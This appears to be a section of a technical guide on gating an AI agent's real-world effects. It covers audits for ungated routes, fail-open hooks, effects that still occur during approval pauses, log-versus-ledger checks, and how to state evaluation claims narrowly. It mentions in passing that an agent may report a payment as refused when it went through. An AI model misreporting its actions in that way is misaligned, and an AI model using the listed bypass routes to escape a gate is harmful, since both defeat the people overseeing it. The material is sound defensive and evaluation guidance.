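To find ungated routes, the shop can list every effect the agent can have on the world and trace each one to a call to the gate. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* calls this an unmediated-path audit. It is better to start from effects than from tools, because a tool's name may not reveal everything it does. Part of the shop's list might look like this:

| Effect | Route | Gate |
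|---|---|---|
| Money paid to a customer | Refund tool | `refund_gate` |
| Money paid to a customer | Order tool, because cancelling an order triggers an automatic refund | None |
| Money paid to a customer | Nightly job that resends failed payments | None |
| Store credit | `issue_credit` | None |

Static analysis can help by searching the code for every place that calls the payment system. It may miss calls that the program looks up by name while running, and calls from plug-ins installed later or from services whose code is elsewhere. It also depends on people having thought of each effect, such as a payment, that the analysis should look for.

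Even a careful count of checked paths can be wrong. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gate built into an experimental operating system, originally claimed "123 paths, 100% mediated". A later version withdraws that claim. A test program running inside the system found 59 paths from an agent to the system, and only 43 of them went through a check. The new count includes only synchronous paths, in which the caller waits for the result, so it may leave out background work.

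### Denying by default

A list can omit a route, so the operating system or network should block everything that nobody has explicitly allowed. The shop could give the payment credentials only to the gate and block all connections except the gate's from the agent's machines to the systems that hold money and credit. An ungated `issue_credit` would then fail the first time someone tried it, and the engineer would have to ask for access.

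*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes this kind of arrangement for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Rules limit the agents' outgoing network traffic, and a gateway sits between the agents and their tools. The proposed system accepts tool servers only from an internal registry. It also stores a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each tool's description when someone approves the tool, so that later edits to the description can be detected.

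Network rules can't allow one action and block another if both use the same connection. If the payment provider handles refunds and credits at one address, a program allowed to connect for refunds can also issue credits, unless the provider offers credentials with narrower permissions. Agents can also have effects without using the network. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) presents a gate that uses the operating system's kernel to block network routes that bypass it, but this does not confine a malicious tool that acts through shared files or shared memory. A fingerprint of a tool's description doesn't change if someone alters only the tool's behaviour.

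### Testing each route end to end

For each route on the list, a tester should use a test account to send a forbidden request through the real application, then check the database for its effect. The agent's reply isn't enough, because an agent can say a payment was refused when it actually went through. The tester should also send a permitted request by the same route. If the permitted request fails too, the forbidden one may have failed only because of something like an expired password.

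*ZeroGate* recommends two further tests. The first calls the destination directly with the agent's own credentials, and this call should fail. The second stops the gate and checks that no other worker can carry out the protected action. A trial in log-only mode can't replace these tests because that mode doesn't block any actions.

Human approval needs its own test, because an agent can request several actions at once. For example, it might request a refund that needs a manager's approval and, in the same step, e-mail the customer that the refund is on its way. If the manager then rejects the refund, the e-mail has already been sent.

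Khan found that other effects could still happen while an agent was paused for approval. This occurred in all five of the tested agent frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The tests used small programs with no language model, so the result doesn't depend on how a model behaves. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 effects due in the same step as the approval request happened during the pause, and none of the 694 due in later steps did. Khan doesn't claim that each case is a bug, since the designers may have meant the pause to hold back only the action awaiting approval, but an operator could reasonably expect a paused agent to do nothing.

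The problem also occurs with real models, though how often depends on the task. It appeared in 215 of 1,200 runs in one of Khan's experiments. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the gap remained but had no effect.

End-to-end tests cover only the routes on the list and the combinations of actions that someone tries.

### Crashes and timeouts

The shop should also stop the gate, delay its answer past the time limit and make it return an unreadable answer, checking each time whether a payment goes through. Gates often let the action proceed by default when they fail, as Claude Code's user-written hooks do. A user who has set Claude Code to block actions when a hook fails can test that setting safely. Anthropic's documentation suggests pointing the hook at a script that doesn't exist and asking for a harmless command, such as listing the files in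 a folder. Claude Code should refuse to run the command. The setting has no effect on hooks that run in the background.

A gate can also fail open without a visible error. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter that screens text going into and out of the AI models Microsoft hosts. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered and returns the usual code for success. The only sign is an error message in one field of the response. An application that doesn't check this field will treat the text as if it had passed the filter.

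Failing closed is not always safe either. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot system that halts all actions if its safety layer crashes, but warns that halting may itself cause failures in time-critical work. Delaying a refund by an hour does little harm, so the shop should block refunds when the gate is down.

The action can time out as well as the gate. Khan found frameworks that reported a timeout or cancellation to the caller even though the action still took effect afterwards. If the shop's agent sees a timeout and requests the refund again, the customer may receive it twice. CrewAI, another of the frameworks, reports the timeout only after the late action has finished. OpenAI's Agents SDK avoids the problem for some tools because it does not allow its time limit to be set on them. A tester should therefore wait a while after a reported timeout before checking the ledger.

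These tests cover only the failures that someone simulates. If the payment database returns yesterday's totals, for example, nothing crashes and the gate decides as usual, using outdated totals.

### Comparing the gate's log with the effects

Once the gate is in use, the shop can compare its log with the payment provider's record of money sent. Every payment should match one `ALLOW` for the same customer and amount. Mismatches point to different faults:

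- A payment with no matching decision means that there is a route around the gate.
- A payment after a `BLOCK` means that the application didn't obey the gate.
- Two payments for one `ALLOW` suggest a retry that paid twice.

This comparison can find a route that nobody thought of, but only after an action has used it. It also depends on a complete record of effects. A comparison with card payments alone would never reveal `issue_credit`, so the shop needs the record of credits too. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cautions that a sandbox doesn't necessarily log every event. The record should also come from a system other than the agent's application, because one fault in that application could remove an action from both logs. The comparison can't detect a refund that the gate wrongly allowed, because the refund appears in both logs.

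### What to check again after a change

Each kind of change invalidates only some of the evidence. The table applies when only one thing changes at a time.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, plug-in or background job | List of effects, network rules, end-to-end tests, and any assumption that every effect passes through the gate | Tests and proofs of the gate's own code |
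| New model behind the agent | Failure rates and attack results, because the requests will differ | Tests and proofs of a gate with fixed rules |
| New model or prompt inside a learned gate | All measured error rates | Tests that the application obeys the gate's answer |
| New policy | Expected answers, specifications, proofs that use them, and error rates | List of effects, if the policy protects the same things |
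| New gate code | Compile checks, static analysis, tests, proofs, error rates, and crash tests | List of effects |
| New configuration, such as a mode, permission or time limit | End-to-end tests, crash tests and network rules | Tests and proofs of code that doesn't depend on the setting |
| New version of the framework or operating system | End-to-end tests, crash tests, and assumptions in proofs or static analysis about that software | The review of whether the policy forbids the right things |

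Replacing the agent's model weakens evidence about the whole system more than evidence about a fixed rule. The rule `amount > 200` gives the same result for a given amount whichever model sends it. But a new model may try routes that the old one never used, so a year of matching logs from the old model is weaker evidence about the new one.

A gate's behaviour can change even when its code and settings stay the same. On a Windows machine without Git Bash, a command-line program, a Claude Code hook that fails can block the action if nobody has set what should happen on failure. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook written for Windows' own PowerShell stops blocking on failure once someone installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds Git Bash. The result of a crash test run before the installation would then no longer hold. Setting the failure behaviour explicitly prevents this.

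The shop can automate part of the re-checking by making its build fail if any tool on the tool list has neither a gate nor a written exemption. This check would have caught `issue_credit` on the day the engineer added it. It would have missed the nightly job, which isn't on the tool list, and it would also have missed the order tool if someone had exempted it without knowing about the automatic refunds.

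## Writing and judging an evaluation claim

Managers, auditors and customers rarely read a gate's proofs and test logs. Instead, they read a sentence or two of summary that is often broader than the evidence. For example, "The refund gate passed all its tests" was true of the version that let a customer collect $800 in a day. Readers could not tell from that sentence which tests the shop ran or what harm the tests were designed to detect.

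### The parts of a claim

A well-scoped claim gives the reader:

- The exact version and configuration. The same code can run in enforcing mode or log-only mode, so a version number isn't enough.
- The property, in words that someone could show to be false. "No customer receives more than $500 in refunds a day" qualifies, but "secure" doesn't.
- The class of inputs and, for a claim about attacks, the adversary. When Ulurmak and Kurban recorded attack results for their survey, they noted the target model, who or what judged success, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. If a paper left these out, they kept only a narrower claim without numbers.
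- The environment, such as a copy of the shop with simulated payments.
- The result, with the number of trials and failures, and an interval if the trials are a sample.
- The exclusions, with the reason for each and the date when the team decided on it.
- The trusted base.
- Who tested the gate, who paid them, and whether they also built it.
- What voids the claim, including an expiry date in case nobody notices a relevant change.

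*The Illusion of Evaluation*, by Palia, Gully and Brooks of Microsoft (2026), proposes a 13-part record for claims about AI products. The paper starts from the decision that the claim has to support. One verified failure can justify a repair even if nobody knows how often it happens. Choosing between two versions requires testing both under the same conditions, but the better score doesn't show that either version is ready for customers.

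The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* treats every missing field as a claim that the evaluator didn't make. By that rule, an evaluator whose report mentions no attacker has made no claim about attackers.

### Whether the score measures the property

A score supports a claim only if the test measures the property named in the claim. Evaluators call this construct validity. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Steed and Bergman mention claims about "mathematical reasoning" that rest on accuracy on maths problems.

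A common mistake in evaluating a gate is to measure what the agent reports instead of what happened. Palia and colleagues distinguish between the agent's statement, its request to the tool, the tool's reply, the resulting change in the database, and whether anyone authorised that change. A claim about money paid, for example, has to be checked against the ledger.

Some benchmarks never state the property they are meant to test. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents. Of these, 61% stated no requirements and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without explaining the term. A high score on such a benchmark can't show that a gate enforces a particular rule. Businesses can usually state their requirements more precisely. In three benchmarks with explicit requirements,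 the paper found that ordinary code could enforce 74% of those requirements.

A valid score may still not apply to real use, which is a question of external validity. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider uncertainty interval because the benchmark contains only some of those questions. If a fixed-rule gate always gives the same answer to the same request, one run through 72 requests shows exactly how it handles those 72. Setting an upper limit on its miss rate for other requests requires a fair sample of them. Tests designed to find failures can prove that a fault exists, but they don't show how common it is.

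Official advice on reporting is recent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026. Smith (2026) writes in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalising beyond a benchmark's scope. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval is 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. ISED also asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and how far people checked any automated scoring.

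Average scores can hide what went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly reports average pass rates for agents, but its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that these "can flatten important nuances" when used alone. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives an example. Its researchers used a language model to check transcripts from a customer-service benchmark and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model tested, which the final scores alone would not have revealed. The researchers also want reports to state how severe failures were, and they warn against treating a single run as evidence of reliable performance.

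Most of this advice is for benchmarks of language models. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to define what they are measuring and acknowledge what they exclude. It leaves adversarial tests and tests of agents to other guidance, although a gate needs both kinds of test.

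### Assurance cases

Engineers who must justify the safety of a whole system, such as a railway or a nuclear plant, often write an assurance case. It starts with a claim about the system, gives an argument that breaks the claim into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence. In some newer methods, engineers also record reasons for doubt, called defeaters, and their answer to each.

For the refund shop, the main claim could be that the agent can't cause a customer to receive more than $500 in refunds in a day. The argument is that this claim holds if all three smaller claims below are true.

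| Smaller claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate never approves more than $500 a day for one customer | Machine-checked proof | The running code may differ from the model | Random requests gave the same answers in both, but most possible requests remain untried |
| Every refund passes through the gate | List of effects and network rules | Someone may have overlooked a route | Comparing payments with the gate's log would reveal it, but only after a payment |
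| The application pays only after `ALLOW` | End-to-end tests, including crashes | Some other failure may let a payment through | None yet |

A team with only the proof would see at once that two rows lack evidence. The last row also shows the reviewer a doubt the team hasn't resolved.

The quality of an assurance case depends on how thoroughly people look for reasons to doubt it. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was already safe. Palia and colleagues see a similar risk in their own record, which could become "compliance theater" if companies reward people for filling it in. They recommend that an independent or cross-functional reviewer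 challenge the argument, and that the record preserve any disagreement.

### Common Criteria certificates

Governments have used a formal scheme for claims about security products since the 1990s. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, the manufacturer writes a document called a security target. It identifies the exact product and configuration, the threats the product should counter, the assumptions about its surroundings, and its security functions. A laboratory examines the product against this document, and a certification body issues a certificate. An assurance level from 1 to 7 indicates how thorough the examination was, but a higher level doesn't add threats to the list.

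Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002. The requirements behind it assumed that users weren't hostile and that administrators ran the system well, so they covered only accidental or casual attempts to breach security. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist then at Johns Hopkins University, called the certificate nearly irrelevant to a computer connected to the internet. The documents stated the assumption, but a buyer who saw only "Windows 2000, level 4" would not have known this.

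A certificate also covers only one version of the software. A customer who installs a security update may be running a version that the laboratory never examined, but refusing the update would usually be more dangerous. A gate's owner can reduce this problem by stating which evidence each kind of change invalidates, so that a small change doesn't invalidate all of it.

### Three published claims, rewritten

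**Microsoft's fall to 0%.** Microsoft reported that its shared rule for the demonstration bank "improved on the violations deterministically to zero". The rule is deterministic, because it gives the same answer to the same record. The zero is the result of one set of tests. Together, the words could suggest that violations are impossible. Microsoft did disclose the limits of its synthetic cases, and it didn't pool the 72 prompts with a separate test of 72 longer conversations. A narrower version would be:

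In a demonstration bank agent, one rule shared by all services reduced forbidden behaviour from 8% to 0% on 72 generated prompts, with no failures on permitted requests. The prompts are not a sample of real traffic, so the results can't be used to estimate a real bank's failure rate. The rule prevents a tool from reading a record only if the tool is on the rule's list and the record has the right risk category.

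Sistla and colleagues wrote that Tether "blocks 100% of in-scope attacks" with a false-block rate under 5%. "In-scope" means attacks in which Tether could trace and model every action, though a reader might take it to mean the attacks that such a gate ought to stop. The paper explains this, lists the excluded kinds of attack, describes how the team refined the policy on benchmark traces, and sets out the trusted base. The false-block rate was under 5% for both benchmarks together (4.7%), but on the larger one it was 5.03% (69 of 1,372).

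The paper also describes a separate test in which an AI attacker tried to get past Tether on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the team repaired the faults it found. Another model first discarded any action that it judged out of scope, so this zero has the same restriction as the 100%. The main result could read:

> On recorded runs from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that consisted entirely of foreground actions it could trace and model. It also blocked 5 of 218 harmless runs on one benchmark and 69 of 1,372 on the other. The team refined the policy on traces from these benchmarks, so the results don't estimate how often Tether would block new attacks. They exclude attacks that use background processes or databases, or that put malicious content in permitted files. They depend on the operating system, the tracing and network software,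 and an unproved translation of system calls into actions.

*Prove It, Part 2*, a June 2026 AWS post by Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, states that automated reasoning detects false AI statements, enforces compliance rules and controls agents' actions "with full coverage". The post describes two separate products, and the phrase means something different for each.

The first product checks what a chatbot says. In the post's example, a chatbot tells a customer that $30,000 down on a $350,000 house qualifies for a conventional mortgage. Language models translate the answer into values, such as a down payment of 30,000. A solver, a program that decides whether logical statements can all be true together, then calculates that the down payment is 8.57% of the price and marks the answer invalid because the lender's rule requires 20%. The solver's guarantee does not cover the translation. If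 the models had recorded the down payment as 300,000, the solver would have found no conflict with the rule, and the customer would still have had the wrong answer.

Buliani and colleagues disclose this when they describe the solver's result as provably correct "once the translation is correct". Several models translate each answer, and if the translations differ, the system reports the answer as ambiguous. This helps, but the models can all make the same mistake. According to the post, the checks report problems without blocking the answer, so the application has to act on them.

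The post gives the product's accuracy as "up to 99 percent". In the test behind this figure, which used a question-answering data set from Carnegie Mellon University, more than 99% of the answers the system marked valid were in fact valid. The figure doesn't measure the share of wrong answers the system catches, and it also depends on how often the chatbot is right. In the post's cost example, a company has 100,000 conversations a month. If the system marked 90,000 answers valid and 1% of those were wrong, 900 wrong answers would be marked valid each month.

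A claim of "full coverage" is easier to defend as a comparison with human review. By the post's calculation, paying reviewers to check a tenth of those conversations would cost $8,000 a month. Software can check all of them, though it does not catch every error.

The second product is the Cedar gate in AgentCore, which does block actions and doesn't need a language model to interpret each request. Before deployment, an analysis also looks for policies that allow everything, refuse everything or have no effect. Here, "full coverage" means every tool call that passes through the gateway. The post goes too far when it says the rules hold regardless of bugs in the customer's code, because a faulty tool could pay a different amount from the one the gate approved. The two claims could read:

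Automated reasoning checks can examine every answer that an application submits. Language models translate each answer into logic, and a solver compares it with rules generated from the customer's documents. On one data set, more than 99% of the answers that the checks marked valid were in fact valid. This figure doesn't measure how many wrong answers the checks catch. The checks report problems but don't block answers.

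AgentCore applies the customer's Cedar policy to every tool call that passes through its gateway. The result depends on whether the policy is correct, the gateway is in enforcing mode, and each tool does what its inputs describe.

### A complete claim for the refund gate

Every number, date and test result in this claim is invented. The claim assumes that the shop has fixed the faults described earlier and put every known refund route behind the gate.

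| Part | Claim |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the agent may issue refunds without a person's approval |
| Version and configuration | Refund gate 2.3, with the policy dated 1 August 2026, in enforcing mode. It blocks a refund if the ledger doesn't answer within two seconds |
| Property | The shop pays a refund only if the customer has verified their identity in this session, the amount is above $0 and at most $200, and the customer's refunds that day total at most $500 |
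| Inputs | 1,000 forbidden and 2,000 permitted requests, each from a different customer, drawn at random from 1.8 million received from September to November 2026. A separate program sorted the requests, and two employees checked each one in the sample |
| Adversary | One outside tester who had the code and spent five days trying to obtain a forbidden refund |
| Environment | A copy of the shop with simulated payments and each customer's refund history restored |
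| Test results | The shop paid none of the 1,000 forbidden refunds (95% upper limit 0.30%). The gate blocked 6 of the 2,000 permitted ones (0.3%, interval 0.1% to 0.7%). The outside tester obtained no forbidden refund. All 14 regression tests ran and passed |
| Proof | In the model, no sequence of requests, including simultaneous ones, takes a customer's refunds above $500 a day |
| Exclusions | Store credit, which has its own gate, and stolen logins. The team set these on 20 November, before testing. It also replaced 12 forbidden requests because it couldn't restore the customers' histories. If the gate would have missed all 12, the miss rate would be 1.2% |
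| Trusted base | The login service, the ledger and its locking, the server clock, the network rules, the proof checker, and the match between the model and the running code, which agreed on 100,000 random requests |
| Who tested | The shop's security team, which didn't build the gate, and the outside tester, whom the shop paid |
| What voids it | Any change to the gate, policy, tools, configuration or payment provider, or a payment with no matching `ALLOW`. A new model behind the agent voids the measured rates but not the proof. The claim expires on 1 June 2027 |

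The next table sets this evidence against the six questions about a gate's safety.

| Question | Evidence | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | None | A verified customer who bought nothing can still get a refund |
| Code | Separate types for dollars and cents, a static rule that no error leads to `ALLOW`, the regression tests and the proof | The code and the model may differ on a request that nobody tried |
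| Facts | Taint analysis shows that the identity check uses the login service and not the agent's word | The login service may have identified the wrong person |
| Coverage | List of effects, network rules, and a forbidden request sent by each known route | A route that nobody listed |
| Effect | No payment went through when testers stopped the gate, delayed it or made its answer unreadable | Other failures, such as a ledger that returns yesterday's totals |
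| False blocks | 6 of 2,000, all for customers with an earlier failed refund that the gate still counted | The rate during a busy sale, when more payments may fail |

The 1,000 forbidden requests tested the code, the facts and the effect together, but only for the kinds of request that ordinary customers make. The sample omits any kind of forbidden request that the sorting program wrongly classed as permitted. The five-day search is evidence about one attacker's efforts and does not provide a miss rate.

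Palia and colleagues end each record with a short statement of what the evidence supports, what it doesn't establish and what to do. For the refund gate, it could be:

> The evidence supports the claim that refund gate 2.3, in this configuration, enforces the refund policy on requests from ordinary customers. It doesn't show how often the gate would fail against attackers, or whether the policy prevents fraud. If the shop compares payments with the gate's log every day, the agent may issue refunds without a person's approval, except to customers with no recent purchase.

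The last condition deals with the open question about the policy, which no further test of the gate's code could settle.

### Warning signs for a reviewer

A misleading claim can consist entirely of true statements, so a reviewer should look for what is missing. Any of these is a reason to ask for more:

- A pass rate has no denominator. "100%" could mean three out of three.
- The team chose its exclusions after seeing the results. Any gate can reach 100% if its failures count as out of scope. A dated test plan is the best protection.
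- The team tuned the gate on the test set, or tried several versions and reported the best.
- "Verified" or "proved" appears with no property named.
- The claim gives misses but not false blocks. In a second Microsoft test, with 120 requests, a classifier cut forbidden behaviour to 0%, but the agent still failed on 27% of permitted behaviour, as it had before. A stricter prompt also reached 0%, with 47% failures on permitted behaviour.
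- One total combines unlike groups. In Tether's tests, Claude Code's auto mode blocked 35.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.7% on the other. The combined 9.7% is close to the lower figure only because that benchmark supplied most of the runs.
- "Up to" comes before the result, which gives the best case and not the typical one.
- Nobody checked the answer key or the automated judge. Princeton University's researchers found that grading errors in a benchmark made agents look overconfident about tasks they had solved.
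- The number of results is smaller than the number of trials, with no account of the rest.

### Whether buyers can use a qualified claim

Vendors may object that a claim with all these caveats is useless to someone deciding whether to buy the gate. A vendor who admits that nobody has measured its gate's failure rate under attack may lose the sale to one who writes "100% secure". Many buyers also can't judge the details. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that insurers already use evaluation data to price AI coverage, and asks NIST to consider readers who may not understand confidence intervals.

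The objection is right about presentation, since "a 95% upper limit of 0.30%" means little to most managers. With 50 forbidden requests a day, it means the shop should plan for up to about 55 forbidden refunds a year, if requests stay like those in the sample. Some of these could be for more than $200, so the shop also has to estimate what each might cost. A manager can then compare the total with the cost of having staff approve refunds. Exclusions can be just as plain, as in "the gate doesn't check whether the customer bought anything".

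A buyer who isn't told the caveats finds out about the risks later, after relying on the gate in a situation that nobody tested. But a long list of caveats can hide the one that matters, and a vendor may write it mainly to avoid liability. Palia and colleagues argue that gaps matter only when their consequences for the decision are explicit. Each important caveat should therefore come with a response, such as a further test, a restriction or monitoring. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that their record improves decisions.

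Some details should stay private. ISED advises evaluators to withhold attack methods from the public and share them with trusted bodies or the developer. The refund shop could publish how long its outside tester tried and what the tester knew, but keep the attack methods private.

Buyers can reduce the commercial advantage of a vague claim by asking every vendor for the same parts of a claim, though one honest vendor can't remove that advantage alone. A writer in Corporate Compliance Insights suggests asking "What did this evaluation actually prove?" instead of whether the AI passed. People often repeat a headline without the pages behind it, so the main limit belongs in the headline, as in "The refund gate enforces our refund policy for ordinary customers, but we haven't measured how often it fails under attack."
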